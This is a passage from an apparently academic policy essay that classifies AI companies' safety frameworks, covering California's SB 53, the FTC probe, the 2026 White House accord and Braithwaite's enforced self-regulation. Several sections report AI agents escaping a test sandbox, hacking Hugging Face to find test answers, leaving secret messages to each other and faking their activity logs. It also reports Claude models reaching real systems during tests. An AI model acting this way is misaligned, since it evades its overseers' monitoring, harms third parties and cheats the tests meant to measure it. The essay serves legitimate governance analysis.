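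*s* < (*p*₀ − *p*₁) × *L*,

where *s* is what the framework costs the company, *L* is what the law would cost it, and *p*₀ and *p*₁ are the chances of the law without and with the framework.

The formula depends on how much the company's own document lowers the chance of legislation, not on how high that chance is. One developer among a dozen can do little to lower it compared with an association that speaks for a whole industry, which is one reason "coerced" describes industry codes more naturally than single-firm policies.

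It is also possible that *p*₁ was higher than *p*₀. Legislators can see from a published framework that the practice is feasible, and they can use its text as a starting point. SB 1047's protocol resembled the documents that companies already had, and so does the framework that California's later law, SB 53, requires. If so, writing a framework in 2023 purely to head off a law would have been a poor strategy.

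Finally, *L* can be negative, and the prospect of a law cannot coerce a company that would welcome it. Some developers wanted regulation, or said they did. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked a Senate subcommittee in May 2023 for an agency that would license powerful models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Bletchley summit that he saw his company's policy as a prototype for regulation rather than a substitute. Such statements should not be taken at face value, since a company may endorse regulation in general and resist every actual bill. OpenAI opposed SB 1047, arguing that Congress should set the rules, while Amodei wrote to Newsom that the benefits of the amended bill probably outweighed its costs.

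There is fairly good evidence that the earliest framework had other sources. The nonprofit ARC Evals, now called METR, had been developing the concept of a responsible scaling policy and published its own explanation of it a week after Anthropic's policy appeared. Anthropic wanted rivals to follow, and a company that believes its product could be catastrophic has a clear motive to plan ahead. Reputation also mattered. Stelling and colleagues cite research suggesting that AI companies often respond to public evaluation, particularly where reputation affects hiring or relations with regulators. These motives are hard to separate from government pressure, because a company that cares about its standing with regulators is responding to government even if no official has threatened anything.

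A company may also have two reasons to publish a safety framework, each sufficient by itself: its researchers insist on it, and its lawyers expect legislation. It would still publish if either reason were removed, so neither passes the usual test for a cause (would this have happened without it?), even though the decision plainly had two causes. The chemical companies' motives were mixed too, but the record of that industry covers many years, while the AI record covers less than two years and consists mostly of announcements written for the public.

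Board minutes or internal emails could settle whether companies were coerced, and such records do sometimes come out. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* mentions company emails, seen by *The New York Times*, in which OpenAI executives pressed for faster model testing months before the company's AI broke into the platform Hugging Face. But those emails concern a particular model, and no similar records have surfaced about why any company adopted its framework. Without them, calling the frameworks coerced means guessing what companies would have done if politicians had taken no interest in AI.

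The evidence against calling the frameworks coerced is stronger for some companies than for others. Anthropic adopted its framework before any government asked for thresholds, and it supported a law that would have required them. The companies that published in February 2025 were mostly acting on a promise they had made to governments, close to its due date. That promise probably explains the timing and may explain why some of the documents exist, but acting on a promise is different from responding to a threat.

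### Where "quasi-regulation" fits better

The February 2025 frameworks fall into the gap between Black's types, where government encourages an industry without threatening it. The Australian category of quasi-regulation covers this gap. It can be applied without inferring a company's motives, because public documents show whether rules lack legal force and have government endorsement.

The Seoul commitments fit the category of quasi-regulation almost perfectly. Two governments announced the text, an intergovernmental summit served as the deadline, and no signatory could be taken to court for missing it. The White House commitments of 2023 fit too. The frameworks themselves are one step removed from these agreements. Governments endorsed the promise to write a framework but did not endorse, or even necessarily read, what each company wrote. Meta, for example, set its own thresholds. A framework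 from February 2025 is therefore more accurately described as single-firm self-regulation that a quasi-regulatory agreement called for.

The category does not fit Anthropic's policy of September 2023, because no government had endorsed the policy when it appeared. "Voluntary" is the better label, though Anthropic had already signed the White House commitments. Even that label applies only until May 2024, when Anthropic promised governments that it would have a framework. From then on, the existing policy also served to keep a public promise, even though its text did not have to change.

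Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, instead sorts arrangements by design. He compares six existing ways of governing AI, from American sentencing software to medical device approval, and classifies the frontier developers' voluntary commitments as transnational, private "self-governance". He also considers them the weakest of the six in institutional design. He suggests that the commitments may be voluntary simply because the companies designed them that way. This explanation fits the content of the frameworks well, but it fits the decision to have one less well because governments took part in that decision from Seoul onward.

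### Does a voluntary promise bind anyone?

Critics of the frameworks often object that it doesn't matter whether they are called voluntary or coerced, because a company that can rewrite or ignore its promise has not bound itself either way. Rost's standard for accountability, taken from the political scientist Mark Bovens, requires that somebody be able to see what the company does, make it justify itself, and impose consequences. Under a purely private framework, outsiders may be able to see what the company does, but they have no right to demand a justification or impose consequences.

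Lawyers point out that a company can break the law by misrepresenting a policy it adopted voluntarily. In the United States, Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the act, has long applied this section to policies that companies were not legally required to have, including online privacy policies. Few American websites had to publish a privacy policy in the 1990s, but in 1998 the FTC brought a case against the web-hosting company GeoCities for misdescribing what it did with users' data. Facebook settled similar charges with an order that took effect in 2012, and in 2019 it paid $5 billion for breaking that order.

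Under the FTC's 1983 policy statement, a statement, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably in the circumstances and is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what they choose or do. A developer that advertised a safeguard it had never built would be in serious trouble under this test, but the typical breach of a framework would be much harder to pursue.

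Vague wording makes it hard to prove that a company misled anyone about its standards. Stelling and colleagues found that every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and that thresholds often rest on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" with no measurable conditions attached. Materiality is another obstacle. Someone choosing a chatbot subscription may not know or care what the developer would do about a model that could help make a pathogen. A business customer or an investor is more likely to care, but misleading investors falls under securities law, which has its own tests.

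A third difficulty is that companies may change their policies. A developer that openly drops a safeguard and then follows its new policy is not misrepresenting what it does. Deception law therefore holds a company to its current public statements, not to any level of safety. It can even reward vagueness, because a company that promises less has less to misrepresent. The FTC's authority over "unfair" practices is a partial remedy, since it covers practices that cause substantial injury which consumers cannot reasonably avoid and which benefits do not outweigh. But that authority applies whether or not the company promised anything, so it does not enforce the framework itself.

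The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first deceptive statement. It first obtains an order, then fines the company if it breaks that order, as happened with Facebook.

The reply still has force, and the FTC is now testing it. On September 30, 2026, the agency confirmed an investigation of Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. According to press reports summarized in Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026), the agency had opened the investigation that summer, was looking into allegations of unfair or deceptive acts, and planned to ask METR for information. Two weeks later, Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* that the agency had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic. The FTC has not described the conduct it is examining, so it is not known whether any company's framework is part of the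 case. *FTC advancing on its AI safety probe* (Gold, 2026) notes doubts about how far the investigation will go under an administration that prefers light regulation.

Brinsa (2026), in *AI Safety Promises Are Becoming Federal Evidence*, argues that investigations like this could turn voluntary safety statements into evidence. His leading example is a set of tests in which Anthropic's prompt told its Claude models that they were in a simulation with no internet access. A misconfiguration had left the machines online, and three models got into the real systems of three organizations. The example shows that a document can be far from the facts, but it is a weak example of legal deception because the false statement was made to an AI model, not a customer. A public claim that the company isolates its test machines would be a better example.

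Deception law changes the answer to only one of the classification questions, who punishes a breach, and only in part. Government can punish a false statement about the rules but not a breach of the rules as such. Defamation law related to the British press code in much the same way.

### The White House accord of 2026

The hardest current case to classify is an agreement that nearly everyone involved calls self-regulation but that the President signed. On September 29, 2026, Trump and leaders of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, also called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for artificial intelligence. All six already had frameworks. Amazon and Microsoft also have frameworks but are not among the six.

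The companies agreed to set up "robust internal controls" that monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended, and to give oversight staff enough power to stop models from breaking into computer systems. They also agreed to have an independent auditor assess whether the controls work and to create a board committee to review the internal and external reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the industry's "self-policing", while Duball notes that nobody announced a way to enforce it. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) observe in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the companies were already taking some of these steps or had previously promised to.

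The accord originally had no dates. Those came on December 3, after a meeting between the six companies and the Super Intelligence Force, the task force that Trump set up to oversee AI policy. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what each company has now undertaken:

| Due | Commitment |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
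| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

The pledges remain voluntary, and auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could meet the December date by signing a contract. The standards due in January are internal, so each company decides what counts as the minimum.

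The accord fails even the narrow test for voluntary self-regulation because government was directly involved. The president signed the text, officials met the companies to agree the dates, and the White House published them. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, calls the accord a voluntary document on the way to a self-regulation standard. He is right in the everyday sense of "voluntary".

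The case for "coerced" starts with a sentence in the accord itself: "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations." Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, likewise described the agreement as a start. This is a mild threat, and the administration's other actions that day weakened it. Trump promised never to stifle the technology and ruled out support for "guardrails". *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Congress was at an impasse, and Trump opposed federal legislation anyway. Like the 2023 commitments, the accord's sentence also treats voluntary steps as a bridge to law. It suggests turning the companies' steps into law, not sparing them a law if they comply.

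In October the task force's leaders used harsher language, warning AI companies that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". But the task force did not discuss new laws or rules at its first official meeting, on October 15, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). It also has no statutory authority, as *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026) notes. A body without legal powers can still embarrass a company or influence agencies that have them, but it cannot carry out a threat to legislate.

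One of its vice chairs does have legal powers. Andrew Ferguson is chairman of the FTC, which is investigating at least two of the six signatories, and he attended the December meeting where the companies agreed to the dates. The investigation had begun by the summer, but the press first reported it on September 30, one day after the signing, and it is not clear whether the companies knew of it when they signed. By December they certainly did, since two of them had received subpoenas. Pressure behind the dates is therefore easier to establish than pressure behind the accord. There is no evidence that Ferguson linked the two matters, though he would not have needed to. But any pressure came from enforcement of an existing law, whereas Black's "coerced" type concerns a threat of new legislation. One can stretch the definition to cover enforcement, but then every investigated industry's reforms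 would count as coerced.

Quasi-regulation fits the accord better, since the accord is an agreement between government and industry that has no legal force but carries the highest endorsement available. Black's "bilateral regulation", a deal between government and particular firms, fits about equally well and makes it clearer that the accord covers only six companies. Both labels have the advantage of not depending on what would have happened without the White House, which is even less clear than it was in 2023. The auditor may change little at Anthropic, which already commissioned a yearly outside review, but the accord could be the only reason a company without such an arrangement hires an auditor.

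Deception law may end up as the accord's only legal support, but it has a gap. The White House released the December commitments on its own X account, and for a deception claim the FTC would want statements by the companies themselves, such as a press release claiming to have met the deadline or a description of the audit in a sales document. A company that missed the December 31 deadline without making such a statement would have broken its word to the president, but it might not have deceived any customers.

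The task force has 120 days from the adoption of its charter on October 15, or until about February 12, 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology. That deadline is less than two weeks after the last of the companies' dates.

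## Mandated self-regulation: state laws that require a framework and hold the developer to it

The White House accord left the question of turning voluntary steps into law for later, but California had already done so for safety frameworks. Governor Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on September 29, 2025, a year after he vetoed SB 1047 and a year before the accord. Since January 1, 2026, the act has required the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it.

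In the findings of *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the California Legislature credited the major AI developers with having "voluntarily established" safety frameworks as a best practice, but added that not all of them were reporting enough to protect the public. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compared state bills and found that elsewhere, too, the most demanding bills failed and modest ones close to what industry already did became law.

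### Which developers the act covers

SB 53 sorts developers by computing power and revenue. A "frontier developer" is one that has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations (single arithmetic steps). The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a model first trained with 7 × 10²⁵ operations exceeds the threshold if the developer adds another 4 × 10²⁵ afterward.

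Only a "large frontier developer" needs a framework. This is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Smaller frontier developers must still report serious incidents, publish basic facts about each new model (such as its intended uses), and avoid false statements about catastrophic risk.

Both measures are rough proxies for danger. If a company produced a dangerous capability with a smaller training run, the act would not apply to that model. Starting by January 1, 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions, but the legislature would have to make any changes.

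### What a framework must address

A large developer's framework has to describe how the company approaches ten things:

- using national and international standards and industry best practices;
- setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities and testing models against them;
- applying safeguards based on the results;
- reviewing the tests and safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company;
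- using third parties to assess risks and safeguards;
- updating the framework;
- protecting unreleased model weights from theft and tampering;
- identifying and responding to critical safety incidents;
- running the company internally so that all of this happens;
- managing the risks of its own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.

The act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only three ways a model could do this: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.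 Companies may cover other risks, but California does not require it.

Almost everything else is up to the company. Suppose one developer sets its biological threshold at "the model gives novices any measurable help in growing a pathogen", and another sets it at "the model can design and produce a new pathogen by itself". Both have met the act's requirement to define a threshold. The state could then fine the first company for releasing a model without the safeguards it had promised, but not the second for releasing an equally capable model without those safeguards. A company that promises more risks more penalties, so the act gives companies an incentive to be vague, as deception law does.

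According to a September 2025 California Assembly analysis, the bill prescribes no particular standards and only requires developers to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risk. On that reading, a company could satisfy the item on third parties by writing that it uses none. A July 2025 draft would have required yearly outside audits, according to another Assembly analysis, but the final act does not.

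### Following the framework, changing it and telling the truth about it

SB 53 requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework. A developer that fails to comply with its framework breaks the law even if no harm follows.

The company may change its framework at any time and must review it at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of the change, so the public may not learn that a company has dropped a safeguard until a month later. The act does not specify which version binds the company in the meantime. It also does not define "material", and it gives no official the power to reject a change or its justification.

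Alongside the framework, a large developer must publish a report with each new model that summarizes its risk assessments and their results, how outsiders were involved, and the other steps it took under the framework. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, it must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of the catastrophic risks from using its models internally. Developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

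SB 53 bars frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and bars large frontier developers from making such statements about their compliance with their own frameworks. This goes further than the FTC's deception test, because a false assurance to a journalist or a legislator could be a violation even if no customer heard it. A company has a defense if its statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

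That defense applies only to statements. The text of the act has no such defense for a company that fails to follow its framework because it honestly misread it, though the penalty depends on the severity of the violation, up to $1 million each. Only the state's attorney general can sue for it. For the smallest company that needs a framework, $1 million is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue. The act is unclear on whether a breach that lasts for months counts once or many times.

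| Matter | What SB 53 fixes | What the developer decides |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | A large developer must have a framework and publish it | Its title, its length and what other safety policies to keep beside it |
| Risks | The definition of catastrophic risk | Whether to cover anything else |
| Thresholds and safeguards | The framework must describe them | How high the thresholds are and how strong the safeguards |
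| Changes | Yearly review; publication and justification within 30 days | What to change, when and why |
| Incidents | Four kinds of reportable incident, and deadlines | The first judgment on whether an event is one of them |
| Breach | Up to $1 million per violation, through the attorney general | How demanding the rules are that it could breach |

### New York, Illinois and Washington

New York has passed a similar law, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), the version that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred companies from releasing models that posed certain risks. That ban would have set a very different kind of floor on content, because a company could not have met it by describing its own approach. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate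 Frontier AI* (2026) does not mention the ban in its comparison of the enacted laws. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for AI company staff, describes the final act as quite similar to California's, except that it requires more detailed frameworks and faster incident reports. New York's law therefore sets the same kind of floor as California's, but a somewhat higher one.

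Illinois became the third state to require a framework on July 6, 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Frameworks must cover the same ten topics as in California. The Illinois law changes who checks developers, because large developers must also pay for a yearly independent audit. Both the framework and audit requirements start on January 1, 2028.

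A year before that, Illinois will begin to require a different document. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement covers matters such as the company's identity, owners and contacts, but not its safety framework. Filing it therefore gives the state no say over the company's rules, even though the requirement resembles licensing.

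Both states also raise the maximum penalty to $3 million for repeat violations.

Federal politicians have tried several times to displace laws like these. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. SB 53 became a top target in Washington as soon as Newsom signed it, according to The New Republic, and in December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot override a state statute by itself. According to CSIS, the government wants a federal framework that would preempt the state laws, but Congress had not passed one by the fall of 2026.

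If Congress passes one, SB 53 gives way to it, as any state law must. The act also does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a developer and a federal agency. That exception could matter sooner because it does not need a vote in Congress.

### Is SB 53 only a disclosure law?

Most descriptions of SB 53 do not use the word "self-regulation". The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) treats it as a disclosure law. Senator Scott Wiener's office, in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, presented it as a "transparency requirement", and "transparency" is in the act's name. The label is reasonable because the framework only has to *describe* the company's approach to each topic, the legislature said it intended to create more transparency, and nothing in the act makes any model safer if its developer chooses to promise little.

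One test of the label "mandated self-regulation" is whether a company can be penalized for breaking its own rule even if it honestly admits it. In the first year of its policy, Anthropic finished a round of evaluations three days late, told the public and then lengthened the interval between rounds. Under a law that required only disclosure, it would have done nothing wrong, because what it disclosed was true. Under SB 53, the late evaluations would have been a failure to comply with the framework, and the attorney general could have sought a penalty, presumably a small one. The act lists this failure separately from false statements and failure to publish, so the duty to comply must go beyond the duty to be honest.

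Defenders of the disclosure label can answer that the company could have lengthened the interval before the deadline passed. It would then have had to publish only the new text and a reason for the change. They might argue that, since a company can change any of its rules this way, the duty to comply amounts to a duty to announce deviations on time.

A company that sees a problem coming can rewrite its rule to avoid a breach, but many breaches come to light only afterward, when an employee or an outsider notices that a test never happened. Nothing in SB 53 lets a company amend its framework retroactively. The company also has to justify any rule change in public, which is harder than quietly letting a deadline slip.

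A Brookings analysis errs in the other direction by crediting the act with turning debates about AI safety into "a duty of care" that regulators and courts can evaluate. Such a duty would let a court ask whether a company had been careful enough. SB 53 mentions "due care" only in its findings, where lawmakers observed that safety would partly depend on it, and not in its section on penalties. The act lets the attorney general ask whether a company followed the framework it wrote, but not whether that framework was good enough. Ordinary negligence law still applies.

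Mandated self-regulation falls between these two readings. Black's definition requires a broad framework, which here consists of the ten topics and the definition of catastrophic risk. The developer writes the rules and must have internal governance to carry them out, and the state can punish breaches. Priest's "firm-defined regulation" of mines and railways is an even closer match, because the rules here are written by a single firm, while Black's examples were professions. Unlike in Priest's category, though, no agency has to approve the text. Other parts of the act, such as the reports that come with each model, are ordinary disclosure rules.

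SB 53 is also meta-regulation in Coglianese's sense if California left the content to companies on purpose, and the evidence that it did is fairly strong. A working group that Newsom convened had recommended an approach it called "trust but verify". In a Carnegie Endowment report, *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) explain that the state relies on companies to design their own risk management because they hold much of the technical expertise. In return, the companies have to disclose the evidence behind it, and public bodies can check their claims. Ziosi and colleagues want this evidence to inform later and better laws, which is close to Scott's idea of regulation as learning.

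But politics also shaped the act. Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill after heavy lobbying, and he said SB 53 "does a little, not enough" (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard*, 2025). An earlier analysis by the Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes the act as a "lighter touch" with requirements that companies can fill in as they establish best practices. California seems to have chosen mandated self-regulation deliberately but settled for a weak version of it.

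### Enforcing a self-written rule: the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public test of the duty to comply came five weeks after SB 53 took effect. On February 5, 2026, OpenAI released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. *OpenAI's new model leaps ahead in coding capabilities* (Goldman, 2026) describes the model's cybersecurity risks. OpenAI said in its safety report that this was the first launch it was treating as "High" in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. It had no definitive evidence that the model reached that level but could not rule it out.

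*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, then accused OpenAI of breaking its framework and therefore the law. When a model's cybersecurity risk is High, the framework calls for extra safeguards meant to stop the model itself from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. The Midas Project said that OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release.

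OpenAI replied that its framework did not require the extra safeguards in this case because, on its reading, they apply only when High cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. Its tests and its internal Safety Advisory Group had found no such ability in GPT-5.3-Codex. The company conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified the intent in the model's safety report. It also said it was "confident" that it complied with SB 53.

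Critics rejected both parts of the reply. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that he did not find the documents ambiguous. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously, so OpenAI could not be sure the new one lacked long-range autonomy. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure such autonomy and relied on substitute tests.

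Part of the allegation is therefore not in dispute. OpenAI treated the model as High, and in its defense argued that the rule did not apply, rather than that it had followed the rule. Whether OpenAI broke its framework depends on what the framework meant on the day of the release.

If the policy were purely voluntary, the company's own reading of it would settle the matter. Under SB 53, a court would make the final decision if the attorney general brought a case. The state would have to prove that GPT-5.3-Codex counts as a frontier model, that the Preparedness Framework was the framework the act refers to, that the safeguards rule applied to this release, and that OpenAI did not meet it. OpenAI could also argue that applying the High label as a precaution did not trigger every duty attached to that level.

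A separate problem is whether the clarification in the safety report changed the framework. If it only explained what the framework had always meant, OpenAI had no further duty. But if it narrowed the rule, it changed the framework, and a developer that makes a material change must publish the new text with a justification. A company that could amend its rules by interpreting them in other documents would avoid the only procedural requirement SB 53 places on amendments. The Midas Project's complaint that OpenAI should have cleared up any confusion before the release addresses this problem.

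OpenAI's statement that it complied with SB 53 could in principle be a violation too, if it was false. The good-faith defense would help the company a great deal, because it had published its reading of the rule and the reasons for that reading.

The attorney general's office told Nolan it was committed to enforcing state law but could not confirm or deny any investigation. No enforcement action over the release has become public since. On August 10, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at a committee hearing that it was still "unclear" whether anyone was complying with SB 53, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, had called the alleged breach "especially embarrassing" because the act requires so little. He summarized it as requiring companies to adopt a safety plan of their choice, be honest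 about it, change it as needed and not violate it.

It is also uncertain which of OpenAI's documents the state could enforce today. Nolan wrote in February that the company's safety commitments were now legally binding in California. In July, in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models...*, she described the Preparedness Framework as voluntary. Between the two articles, OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework to show how its practices align with California's law. Both descriptions could be correct if the newer document is now the legally binding one. But SB 53 defines a framework by what it contains, and the Preparedness Framework contains protocols for managing catastrophic risk. If a company could choose which of its safety policies counts, it could prevent the attorney general from enforcing the stricter one.

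### The incidents that companies did not have to report

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and attacked another company. OpenAI had been measuring how well the models could hack, with their usual safety filters switched off. According to *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, by the public broadcaster KQED, the models found an unknown flaw in the one internal service that connected their environment to the outside, moved from machine to machine until they reached the internet, and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, because they reasoned that it might hold the answers to their test.

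According to Mission Local, a later investigation by METR and the research group Redwood Research found that the AI agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. About 1,200 agents found the message board, and 700 joined the attack.

OpenAI did not have to report any of this to California, according to the state. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, testified on August 10 that the hack "did not meet the threshold". SB 53 requires a report within 15 days of discovering a "critical safety incident", and it defines four kinds:

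1. someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury;
2. a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm;
3. a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
4. a model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

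The deadline drops to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in known damage, which rules out the first three kinds of incident. OpenAI had lost control of its models, but under SB 53 loss of control counts only if someone dies or is injured.

Whether the law's provision on deception applies is less clear than the press coverage suggests. The provision requires no injury, and it excludes only behavior in an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", meaning deception of the developer. OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking. The text therefore contradicts KQED's report that the law covers only incidents that kill, injure or cause catastrophic harm, and that it excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Faked logs and hidden messages look very much like deceptive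 techniques against monitoring.

The remaining question is whether the behavior showed "materially increased catastrophic risk". The case for reporting is that models that can hide from their developer and break into another company's systems have two of the abilities that the act associates with catastrophe. The case against is that these models were trying to cheat on a test, and the act reserves "catastrophic" for more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. METR and Redwood published their findings in late August, after Snow had testified, but his office did not change its position. A spokesperson told Mission Local that SB 53 was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident reportable. That reading is reasonable, though a cautious developer could have reported the behavior under the other reading.

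Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar incidents within days of the hack, and Reuters later tied OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May. Mission Local reports that SB 53 did not cover these incidents either. Companies decide first whether an incident qualifies, and their reports to the state are exempt from public records requests, so outsiders learn of an unreported incident only if the company or a victim announces it. Hugging Face had detected and stopped the intrusion before OpenAI connected the attack to its own test.

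The attack happened during internal use, so the quarterly summaries to the Office of Emergency Services might have covered the danger beforehand. The summaries are also confidential, so the public cannot tell whether they did.

This weakness affects who checks compliance. Americans for Responsible Innovation had argued months earlier that SB 53 holds companies to their own commitments but gives the state no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement would depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The act does protect employees who work on these risks from retaliation if they report a violation, and it requires large developers to let them report anonymously inside the company. But in 2026 the state learned of the most serious known incident through the same channel as the public.

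Officials then turned mostly to other laws. A coalition of state attorneys general told OpenAI that it may have violated consumer protection and data privacy statutes, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Republican attorneys general warned the company to preserve its records, Fox Business reported in *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records*. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced his own investigation of the hack.

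His investigation could still cover the framework, because the duty to comply with it does not depend on whether an incident was reportable. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework called for a halt to further development of any model at the "Critical" level until the company had specified adequate safeguards. Several experts told Nolan that the models behind the hack appeared to have reached that level in cybersecurity. When she asked OpenAI whether they had, a spokesperson said only that a review was under way. Johnston thought a plain reading of the definition suggested they had, but noted a possible counterargument, since the definition refers to finding unknown flaws "of all severity levels". The models had exploited some unknown flaws, but it was unclear whether these were severe enough. He also returned to the February dispute, in which OpenAI's defense had been that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range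 autonomy. The models that attacked Hugging Face had reportedly worked on their own for days, so the company could hardly use the same defense again, though this does not show that it was wrong about the earlier model.

In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Ziosi and colleagues also want the state to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. Wiener told KQED in July that he still considered the law strong, and in September he told Mission Local that the vetoed SB 1047 would have covered the hack.

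New York and Illinois give developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California, but the shorter deadline will not solve the problem. Illinois copied California's four definitions almost word for word, so its law also misses incidents that fall outside them.

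## Enforced self-regulation: Braithwaite's model and what current law lacks of it

SB 53 lets California fine a company for breaking its own safety rules, but gives no official the power to tell the company its rules are too weak. Braithwaite (1982), in *Enforced Self-Regulation*, proposed a model that would give government both powers. He was studying corporate crime in industries such as coal mining and drug manufacturing, and he called his idea "impractical", somewhat ironically.

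SB 53 resembles enforced self-regulation because it combines rules that companies write for themselves with legal penalties. Whether it qualifies depends on how much of Braithwaite's model a law has to contain.

### How the model works

Braithwaite started from the fact that governments cannot afford enough inspectors. In 1969 the US Securities and Exchange Commission inspected 5.5% of the securities dealers who did not belong to the industry's own association. The association had inspected 45% of its members the year before. Company inspectors can also look more closely. At the Australian subsidiary of an American drug company, the health department sent one official for one day each year, with advance warning. The company's head office usually sent three inspectors twice a year, unannounced, and they stayed for more than a week. One quality manager slipped weak samples into his laboratory's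 work to see whether the staff would report them, a test that government inspectors had no legal authority to run.

But companies that are better able to police themselves are not necessarily willing to. Braithwaite expected a purely voluntary program to stop violations that cost the company money, and some that cost it nothing to stop. Managers would commonly ignore recommendations that went further. His model therefore keeps the inside knowledge and takes away much of the managers' freedom to ignore it:

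1. Government compels each company to write rules that fit its own circumstances.
2. A regulatory agency approves the rules or, if they are too lax, sends them back for revision.
3. Citizens' groups and other interested parties comment on the proposed rules.
4. The legislature sets minimum standards, and the agency may not approve rules that fall below them.
5. The company sets up an independent internal compliance group, which does most of the inspecting and enforcing at the company's expense.
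6. Government inspectors audit that group. They check that it is independent, efficient and tough, partly by looking at how many violators the company has disciplined.
7. If managers overrule the group, its director must report this to the agency. A director who fails to do so is criminally liable.
8. Breaking an approved rule is punishable by law.

Companies too small to afford a compliance group would stay under ordinary government inspection.

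The duty to report overruling lets the agency concentrate its few prosecutors on companies that keep disregarding their own inspectors. It would probably also strengthen the compliance director's position inside the company, since managers would know that she must report it if they overrule her. Braithwaite considered having the compliance group report to the board or to a committee of outside directors instead, but thought this would be weaker.

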